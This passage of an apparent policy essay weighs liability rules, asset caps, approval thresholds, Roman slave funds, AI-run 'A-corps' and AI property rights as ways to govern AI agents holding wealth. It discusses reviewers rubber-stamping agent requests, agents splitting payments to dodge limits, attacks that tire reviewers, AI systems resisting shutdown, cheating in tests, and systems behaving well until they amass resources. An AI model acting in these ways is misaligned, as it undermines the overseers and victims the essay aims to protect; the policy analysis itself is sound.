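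The law treats the money as the owner's, so he already has the right to take it back. Strict liability gives him more reason to pay attention, but how much more depends on how much harm he expects. A statute would also have to specify who becomes the deployer when the old one dies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical AI system that people trust to settle disputes and that might keep working long after its owner was gone.

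### Approval without review

If a lender or regulator insists that a person approve the agent's decisions, the person may approve them without examining them closely. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice automation bias, and were studying it long before AI agents existed. Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment for NASA in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act but failed to mention six events. Those students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without the aid missed 0.18. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although they had learned that the aid was fallible and their gauges were not. They still did better overall than the students without the aid, because it was usually right.

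People who supervise AI agents make similar mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were silent, so the code still passed its automatic checks, which the participants knew were incomplete. Participants missed the fault in 43 of the 71 tasks with silent faults, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

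An obvious failure briefly made them more careful. They caught a silent fault 12 times out of 24 when it came in the next task, but 1 time out of 11 when a correct task came in between. If a treasury agent works properly for months at a time, its supervisor will get very few such reminders.

Reviewers seem to get worse at catching dangerous requests as they review more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated alternative. The testers also weren't working on their own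 projects, so people guarding their own money might do better.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work.

Strict liability may not prevent careless approvals, because the firm pays, not the employee who clicks "approve". Making the employee feel responsible may not help either. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants with an AI system's help. Warning them that the system could make errors led them to check more, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) found that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, although pilots who felt accountable anyway did more checking. However, *Check the box!*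 cites a flight-simulator study in which responsibility did reduce automation bias. Adding a second person isn't a reliable fix, since another study it cites found that crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone.

A firm that wants real review therefore has to organise it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears away the skills reviewers need. They recommend building pauses into the software, rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, and giving them work that keeps their skills fresh. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act makes only the providers of high-risk systems responsible for helping reviewers stay aware of automation bias, although deployers control some of its causes, such as how they organise the work. Strict liability would give deployers a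 financial reason to address those causes.

That reason holds only while review saves the firm more than it costs. If the manufacturer's $60,000 supervisor prevented just 13.6% of accidents, he would save the firm $13,600 a year in expected damages, and the firm would do better to replace him with software. Supervisors are thus more likely to approve decisions without real review where a loan agreement or a statute requires a signature than under strict liability alone, because a signature is no defence to a strict liability claim.

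Even an excellent reviewer may leave the agent in control of the money. If a firm hires him to prevent lawsuits, his job is to stop frauds and break-ins and to approve every lawful trade, so the agent still decides how to invest the $40 million.

### Firms that can afford the risk

Strict liability would probably move some AI-held wealth from small firms to large ones instead of returning it to human control. A $5 million judgment would nearly ruin a family firm worth $6 million, but would cost a company worth $5 billion only a thousandth of its value. Large firms can also spread the cost of supervision over more assets. A supervisor who costs $60,000 a year adds an annual expense of 0.15% to a $40 million treasury and 1.5% to a $4 million one.

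The study of Texas oil producers gives this some support, because larger firms took over most of the production that small firms gave up. But those producers were responding to compulsory insurance for a well-understood risk. Insurance could also help small deployers keep their agents, because it would replace a frightening risk with a predictable premium.

Kolt suggests that higher legal standards could have the opposite effect. If the law required more care from specialised agents than from general ones, companies such as OpenAI and Google might stop building specialised agents and leave the work to poorer firms with less reliable products. He presents this as a possibility and gives no data. The argument is also weaker for deployer liability, because it mainly concerns developers and because even the small firms in this scenario can pay for the harm they cause.

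A shift to large firms could reduce accidents, as it may have done in Texas, but it could also increase AI systems' influence on markets. One company that gives $4 billion to copies of the same agent may move prices more than a hundred firms would if each gave $40 million to a different agent. Regulators would have fewer companies to watch, though.

### Pressure for a new kind of company

If deployers could no longer protect themselves with an ordinary company, they would have a strong reason to ask legislators for a special one. In the earlier example, moving the treasury agent into a company with $500,000 saved the manufacturer $75,000 a year. If 10,000 deployers were in the same position, a new form of limited liability would save them a total of $750 million a year, enough to fund a large lobbying campaign.

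They could argue that such forms already exist. *How to Count AIs* notes that Wyoming and Tennessee have statutes recognising "decentralised autonomous organisations", which govern themselves through a computer program. These statutes show that some legislatures will create legal forms for organisations that software helps to run. They don't by themselves show that fear of liability was the reason, so the prediction that strict deployer liability would produce more such statutes is a guess about politics.

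The danger is easier to establish than the likelihood. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* explains that legal personhood for AI could protect manufacturers and users from responsibility and give them less reason to make AI safe. It quotes Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who thought it would be hard to justify making someone immune because he "uses a robot or relies on an AI system". Legislators could attach conditions to a new form, such as compulsory insurance or human oversight, but deployers would have the same reason to lobby against these conditions.

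A modern version of the Roman rule that limited a master's liability to his slave's trading fund might appeal to legislators as a compromise. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that the limit didn't apply if the slave traded on his master's direct orders. Copying that exception would discourage supervision, because deployers could limit their losses by giving their agents as few orders as possible.

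### Limiting control directly

Lawmakers could instead cap the assets that an agent may control alone, or require a person to approve any transaction above a set sum. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests measures of this kind, including limits on AI ownership of assets, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, and taxes on revenue that AI generates. They would work in cases where liability does nothing:

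| What the agent does | Strict deployer liability | $10 million cap | Approval above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breaks into a bank while managing $100,000** | Deployer pays | No effect | No effect |
| **Lawfully turns $10 million into $21.6 million** | Almost no effect | Owner must take back $11.6 million | A person approves the larger trades |
| **Buys a $2 million building at a fair price** | No effect | No effect | A person decides |
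| **Makes 1,000 honest payments of $5,000** | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A cap limits lawful growth however well the agent behaves. It costs the owner whatever the agent would have earned on the money above the cap. Suppose the manufacturer could leave only $10 million with its agent, and an employee earned one percentage point less on the other $30 million. The firm would lose $300,000 a year, plus the employee's pay. Under strict liability, supervision and expected damages together cost it $85,000.

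*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* recounts how a judge imposed something like a cap by reducing Leona Helmsley's bequest to her dog, Trouble, from $12 million to $2 million. Trouble was a single dog, but the manufacturer could divide $40 million among four agents that run on the same model with the same instructions, and lawyers could argue for years about whether that was four agents or one. The cap would therefore have to apply to everything that one owner leaves under AI control. Even then, it would limit how much wealth gathers in one place more than it would limit the total. A million owners who each gave $10 million to AI agents would put $10 trillion under AI control.

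An owner could also get round the cap by having an employee countersign whatever the agent proposes, then claiming that the agent no longer controls the money alone. A regulator would have to find out who really makes the decisions. Victims help enforce a liability rule because they want compensation. But nobody in particular loses money when an agent manages $15 million instead of $10 million, so nobody has much reason to complain.

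Requiring approval only for large transactions costs less, and reviewers may take it more seriously than frequent requests. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that its coding agent proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may have rejected many of the plans because they wanted something different rather than because they noticed a danger, but rejecting a plan for that reason is also a way of staying in control. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. If the treasury agent makes 10,000 payments a year and 250 of them exceed $50,000, requiring approval only above that amount means the reviewer sees about one payment each working day instead of 40.

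Software can enforce part of such a rule. *How to Count AIs* proposes a public register of what each agent may do, so that an agent authorized to spend up to $10,000 couldn't complete a larger purchase. But an agent could split a $180,000 timber order into four orders of $45,000, so the rule would have to add related payments together. Waiting for approval would also cost money when prices move overnight. Attackers may also learn to exploit the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

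The size of a payment is also a crude guide to its importance. Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget but books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. She wants users to be able to set conditions, such as requiring the agent to ask before buying anything non-refundable. Lawmakers could similarly require approval for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as signing a long lease, taking out a loan or giving another agent access to the account.

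A tax could change the owner's choice without setting a limit. If the state took an extra 25% of AI agents' returns, the agent's 8% return would fall to 6%, and the owner would switch to the human manager who earns 7%. He would also have a reason to pretend that the human had made the agent's trades.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that limits on AI influence will probably serve mostly as stopgaps. If only some countries gave up part of the economic benefit of AI to keep people in control, the most powerful economies might end up as those where people had lost the most influence. Strict deployer liability would cost a country acting alone less than a low cap would, since the manufacturer could keep its agent and most of the agent's extra earnings.

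## Should AI-run entities answer with assets of their own instead?

The law could let an AI-run entity own assets and use them to pay for the harm it causes, instead of making the deployer pay. People who favour this think deployers often can't control their agents, and that penalties can't influence an AI system with nothing to lose. They accept that AI systems would then control a good deal of wealth, and some think this would make people safer.

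### The Roman slave's fund

Roman law had an arrangement of this kind. A master could give a slave a *peculium*, a fund of money or goods to trade with. The master still owned the fund and everything the slave earned with it, but he let the slave use it as if it were the slave's own.

According to Mukherjee and Chang, if the slave bought wine on credit and didn't pay, a master who had ordered the deal owed the seller the whole price. Otherwise he owed only up to the value of the fund. Atanasov (2020) gives the full name of this limited claim, *actio de peculio et de in rem verso*. The last words refer to a further rule that the master also owed whatever he himself had gained from the deal.

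Under a third rule, a master who put a slave in charge of a ship or a shop was liable in full for contracts made as part of that job, such as buying stores for a voyage. The same was true if the captain was a free man. Strict deployer liability treats contracts in much the same way. The manufacturer put its agent in charge of the treasury, so a Roman court might well have made the manufacturer pay in full.

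Creditors disliked the cap. In *Callistus's Case*, Zwalve describes how Callistus consulted the emperor Alexander Severus in about 222. Callistus had made a contract with a slave, and the slave's owner said that he owed no more than the working capital at the slave's disposal. Callistus asked whether he could sue for the rest.

Historians disagree about how much the fund helped trade. *Early elements of the corporate form* argues that slave-run businesses had the distinctive features of modern companies, including limited liability and continuity. It also points out that the fund extended the master's liability, but only to the assets that the slave managed. Deployers of AI agents, by contrast, are already bound by most of their agents' contracts, so a Roman-style cap would reduce what creditors can claim.

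*Incomplete Organizations* takes a less favorable view, because people who lent to the slave's business had no first claim on its assets. In *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-run Businesses*, Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci find evidence mostly of small and medium-sized businesses, and suggest that internal problems and limited access to credit held them back. According to Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Roman Business Associations* (2014), no Roman form of joint business led to large firms with publicly traded shares, partly because it was hard to commit money for long. If AI agents traded with similar funds, their lenders would probably be just as cautious.

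The cap mattered less to strangers, because when a slave stole from them or damaged their property, the master generally had to choose between paying the damages and handing over the slave. But a copy of an AI agent would be worth almost nothing to a bank that the agent had broken into.

The Roman rule about the master's gain may be the most useful part to copy. The owner of the $500,000 company took out $400,000 a year in profits, and victims could recover only the last four years' dividends. The Roman rule covered only the master's gain from the deal in dispute, but a modern version could cover all the profits an owner had taken. Victims could then collect $4.1 million after nine years, which is just enough to make hiring the $60,000 supervisor worthwhile for the owner.

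The comparison needs care because the slave was a human being whom the law treated as property. His master could sell him, punish him and take the fund back. Some slaves hoped to buy their freedom with what they had built up, which gave them a strong reason to trade well. No AI agent is known to have a similar hope. Mukherjee and Chang, who oppose legal personhood for AI, use the fund as an example of how law can assign responsibility without recognising a new person. If AI systems turned out to have interests that matter morally, the likeness to slavery would be a reason to reject the arrangement.

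### A company that AI systems run

The most detailed modern proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, from *How to Count AIs*. Identified humans own an A-corp and AI systems run it. It can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. A public register lists its owners, and a change of ownership takes effect only once it is recorded there.

Suppose the manufacturer's owners set up an A-corp to run its treasury. They register it in their own names, transfer the $40 million to it, and give an AI manager a master key (a secret digital code). The manager then issues limited credentials to other AI systems. One system may view bank balances but not move money, while another may pay suppliers up to $10,000 at a time. When an AI system orders a payment, the bank checks its credential against the register in a fraction of a second.

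Anything done with a valid credential binds the A-corp, which can't argue that a junior AI system misunderstood its instructions. This would settle most arguments about the furniture maker's $180,000 timber order. If the register listed a $50,000 limit, the seller's software would reject the order before anybody cut the timber.

Credentials help much less with torts, because an agent doesn't need one to break into a bank's computers. Under the proposal in *How to Count AIs*, an A-corp legally acts only when somebody uses its credential. A legislature would therefore need another way to attribute break-ins, such as tracing the computing power the A-corp had paid for. The proposal does make it easier to find the owner once someone has identified the A-corp.

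### Giving software something to lose

*How to Count AIs* argues that finding the human behind an agent isn't enough. If a Wal-Mart employee murdered several people, nobody would want a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart. The employee knows what he is planning and can prevent the murders simply by not committing them, whereas the company may have had no warning. A deployer is often in the company's position, since it can't check every decision without losing the benefit of having an agent.

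However, a penalty has to fall on the right AI system. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, Anna always gets the blame, and Betty doesn't care what happens to her. Punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. AI systems raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they copy themselves, work in groups and disappear when a task ends. *How to Count AIs* uses the term "thick identity" for the problem of sorting them into lasting units with consistent goals.

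The A-corp is meant to solve this without anyone looking inside the software. An AI system needs computing power whatever its goals, and the A-corp owns the money that buys it. The system with the master key therefore has a reason to share control only with systems whose goals match its own. If it chooses badly, the others spend the money on something else, and the A-corp runs out of funds and closes. Most A-corps that survive should therefore behave like a single agent, and a court can influence them by taking their money.

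There is some support for the theory that AI systems respond to legal penalties in this way. *How to Count AIs* offers an interactive simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal consequences change. In Kouremetis's hacking tests, detailed instructions and a threat of automatic failure made cheating much rarer. However, a threat in a prompt is much simpler than the risk of a lawsuit a year later.

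Even an AI manager that responded perfectly to penalties would have the same problem as a poor human deployer. Suppose that a break-in would earn its A-corp $200,000 and do $5 million of damage, with a 20% chance that the victims trace it. If the A-corp owns $500,000, it has an 80% chance of gaining $200,000 and a 20% chance of losing everything. It comes out $60,000 ahead on average, so the manager goes through with the break-in. The manager would hold back only if the A-corp owned more than $800,000. An A-corp with $40 million would pay an average of $1 million in damages, which would give its manager a strong reason to hold back.

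The penalties therefore work best on AI systems that already control a lot of money. An owner with limited liability also has a reason to take the profits out every year, which leaves the AI system with little money to lose. If the owner leaves the profits in, the penalties become more effective, but the AI system also controls more wealth.

Competition between A-corps doesn't remove the difficulty. It may eliminate badly organised ones in the long run, but an A-corp that is going out of business can't pay its victims.

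### Should the human owners pay too?

*How to Count AIs* would give an A-corp's owners limited liability for two reasons. First, making an owner pay for harm he could not practicably have prevented deters nothing and may be unfair. Second, limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps instead of deploying anonymous agents. An owner could still lose his investment, and he would remain liable for wrongs he ordered or for carelessly creating a dangerous system. Courts could also pierce the corporate veil if he had put in too little money or used the A-corp to hide a fraud.

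The first reason is incomplete, because even an owner who can't supervise an agent can always take the precaution of not using it or giving it less money. Full liability encourages this mainly when the agent is only slightly better than an employee, so it has a modest effect on how much wealth people hand over, but limited liability would weaken even that.

The second reason is a good one while A-corps are voluntary. But *How to Count AIs* also says that voluntary adoption won't be enough, because a pedestrian can't choose which AI system hits him and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. It proposes eventually requiring AI systems that act in public to do so through registered A-corps. Once the law requires this, owners no longer need a reward for complying.

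The proposal accepts that experience might justify making owners pay more often, and that legislators could eventually abolish limited liability for A-corps. Insurance and minimum capital requirements could also protect victims, though they raise the same difficulties as they do for ordinary companies.

### Trade as a reason for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. The proposal applies to future systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and whose goals differ from those of the people around them, whether or not those systems are conscious.

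Under current law, a company that owns an AI system with unwanted goals can switch it off or retrain it. The system would then fail to achieve its goals, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking, although both would be better off at peace:

| | AI system attacks | AI system stays peaceful |
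|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI system 0 |
| **Humans stay peaceful** | Humans 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays more. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each.

A peace treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power, then make another deal the following week. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. The AI system also needs property rights, because a contract is worthless to it if somebody can confiscate its payment.

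Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally just require more deals. This is true only if both sides are very patient. If each deal is worth 0.1% less to them than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3,000 in total, and attacking is still worth more. The figures are only illustrative, and a discount of 0.1% per deal would be enormous if deals took seconds. But the result depends on how the AI system values the distant future, which nobody knows.

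The argument also depends on people having something to sell. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to file her return even if she could do it faster herself. Similarly, a very capable AI system might hire people for minor jobs because its own time was too valuable to spend on them. Salib and Goldstein concede that this could fail, for example if an AI system needed the same scarce energy that keeps people alive. Even when trade is worth more than war, each side might attack if it expected the other to. They think granting the rights early would help show that people intend to cooperate.

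If Salib and Goldstein are right, a barrier to AI-held wealth would deprive powerful AI systems of a peaceful way to pursue their goals, a drawback that liability lawyers don't usually consider. The argument doesn't apply to agents that people can easily control, such as a present-day agent that pays suppliers. But Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late.

They admit that AI systems could use these rights to amass resources, then buy weapons or political influence. They reply that, in their model, a moderately powerful AI system without rights attacks anyway, so rights can at worst delay the conflict. A delay could still make things worse, if the AI system used the time to become so powerful that it no longer had anything to gain from trade. They would therefore attach duties to the rights:

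- **Growth in ability.** An AI system could not improve its own capabilities without human oversight.
- **Power.** It could not invest in weapons or political influence.
- **Disclosure.** It would have to keep records of how it used its computing power and cooperate with monitoring.

Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI system become ungovernable, because the breach might cause no immediate harm. These duties would limit what AI systems did with their wealth, but not how much they had. The reply about delay also depends on the prediction that AI systems would otherwise attack. Someone who thinks people could keep control without granting AI systems rights should count the extra AI-held wealth as a disadvantage.

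*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system should own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power it needs to exist, and that these rights should be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. A court then presumably couldn't seize the AI system's most valuable property to pay victims. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the fear that rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. It argues that a shutdown procedure would be at least as safe and feasible with AI rights as without them, because human-rights law has long experience of resolving conflicts between rights.

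### Agents that obey the law themselves

A different objection to relying on the deployer's liability doesn't involve giving AI systems any property. Cullen O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 4*, considers an agent that tries to benefit its principal, and therefore avoids acts that would leave the principal with a large legal bill. He gives four reasons not to rely on this:

1. The agent may prefer to avoid detection rather than obey the law.
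2. Lawyers disagree about whether vicarious liability covers AI agents.
3. A human employee is personally liable as well as his employer, so an AI agent would be under fewer constraints than a person doing the same job.
4. Liability can influence the agent only if it can work out which acts are unlawful. An agent that can do this could simply obey the law, without first estimating what a violation would cost its principal.

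O'Keefe finds the fourth reason the most decisive. Suppose the treasury agent could earn the manufacturer $200,000 by breaking into a bank's computers and doing $5 million of damage, with only a 2% chance of being traced. The manufacturer's expected liability would be $100,000, so strict liability wouldn't stop an agent that pursued only its principal's profits. An agent that obeyed the law directly would refuse, because the break-in would be illegal however unlikely it was to be detected.

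A statute imposing strict deployer liability would resolve much of the second problem. The other problems weaken the rule less than they seem to, because it works mainly by changing what people do. The manufacturer can supervise the agent, switch to a safer one or keep its money away from AI systems. O'Keefe agrees that encouraging principals to constrain their agents seems important, but thinks it will either be ineffective or do less good than requiring the agents to follow the law.

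He and three co-authors returned to the idea in a 2025 law review article, *Law-Following AI*. Salib and Goldstein describe the idea as developers training AI systems to be internally motivated to follow the law. They would add external penalties by letting victims sue the AI systems, which could lose money or freedoms.

The example of Alice's midnight class shows why such training is attractive. A law-following assistant that found the cloud service down would have declined to hack the servers, and Alice would have missed the class. Nobody's identity would have been stolen, and nobody would have argued about whether Alice, the assistant's provider or the cloud company should pay.

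Training doesn't work perfectly, though. Even the best model in Gray Swan's tests cheated occasionally, and obeying the law can be harder than not cheating, since lawyers often disagree about what the law requires. An agent can also cause an accident without meaning to break any law. A training requirement doesn't compensate the victims of these failures, so somebody would still need to be liable.

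The two approaches complement each other. A deployer who pays for every violation has a reason to buy an agent that commits fewer of them, and developers then have a reason to build one. But it would also be safer to leave $40 million with a law-following agent, so if the training succeeded, strict liability would do even less to discourage people from handing over their wealth.

### Who pays, and who holds the money?

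| | Whom it influences | Who pays a stranger for $5 million of harm | Effect on AI-held wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict deployer liability** | Deployers with enough to lose | The deployer, as far as it can | Small if agents are competent |
| **Roman-style fund** | Deployers, up to the fund and their gains | The fund, plus the deployer's gains | Probably increases it |
| **A-corp with limited liability** | AI managers, and owners up to their investment | The A-corp, as far as it can | Probably increases it, but records it |
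| **A-corp with full owner liability** | AI managers and owners | The A-corp, then its owners | Much like strict deployer liability, but recorded |
| **Property rights for AI systems** | AI systems that have something to lose | The AI system, as far as it can | Increases it, and adds legal title |
| **Law-following agents** | The agents, through training | Nobody, unless another rule applies | Probably increases it, because delegation is safer |

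The fund's entry for strangers assumes that a modern legislature would apply the cap to torts as well as contracts. A-corps and law-following agents could also be combined.

### Creating what the rule was meant to prevent

Anyone who wants to limit AI-held wealth has an obvious objection to A-corps, which are designed to hold it. Moving the treasury agent into a company with few assets saved the manufacturer money, but the arrangement was awkward and a court might have disregarded it. An A-corp with limited liability would offer much the same saving with the legislature's approval, so more people would probably leave money with AI systems.

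*How to Count AIs* addresses the fear that A-corps would lead to an AI oligarchy or a gradual loss of human power. It argues that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to workers who lost their jobs, or to everyone. Taxes might also reduce an AI system's effort less than a person's, because the system may have no use for leisure. Voters could keep AI systems out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

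All of this depends on voters and governments staying in charge as AI systems grow richer, which *Gradual Disempowerment* calls into question. Salib and Goldstein's ban on buying political influence would help, but the human owners of a profitable A-corp could still lobby on its behalf, and they would share its interest in low taxes.

An AI system might also behave well only until it had enough resources to stop. *How to Count AIs* replies that A-corps would make the system's growing wealth visible and give courts something to confiscate. It adds that a system with a lawful way to get richer would have less reason to rebel, and that other A-corps would have reason to protect the legal order they profit from. But a court needs grounds to confiscate anything, and a system that behaved well while it built up resources would give it none until late. The other A-corps might not help either if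 they ran on the same model and had the same hidden goals.

The best argument for A-corps is that strict deployer liability doesn't prevent AI-held wealth either. A competent agent can build a fortune without harming anyone, and the public may never learn that an AI system controls the money. A register would show how much such systems held and who owned them. It would also make a cap easier to enforce, because a regulator could add up everything one person had put into A-corps. Owners who disliked the cap could still give an agent their ordinary log-ins, so registration would have to be compulsory.

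But a compulsory register doesn't require limited liability. Legislators could make every unsupervised agent act through a registered A-corp and make the A-corp's owners pay whatever it couldn't. The manufacturer's owners would then have the same reason to supervise the treasury agent as they would under strict deployer liability, and victims would find them more easily.

That combination would satisfy most of the concerns behind *How to Count AIs*, but it wouldn't answer Salib and Goldstein's argument for peace, which requires AI systems to keep what they earn. An A-corp's owners can take its money whenever they like. Someone who accepts Salib and Goldstein's argument has a reason to oppose any barrier to AI-held wealth, even an effective one.
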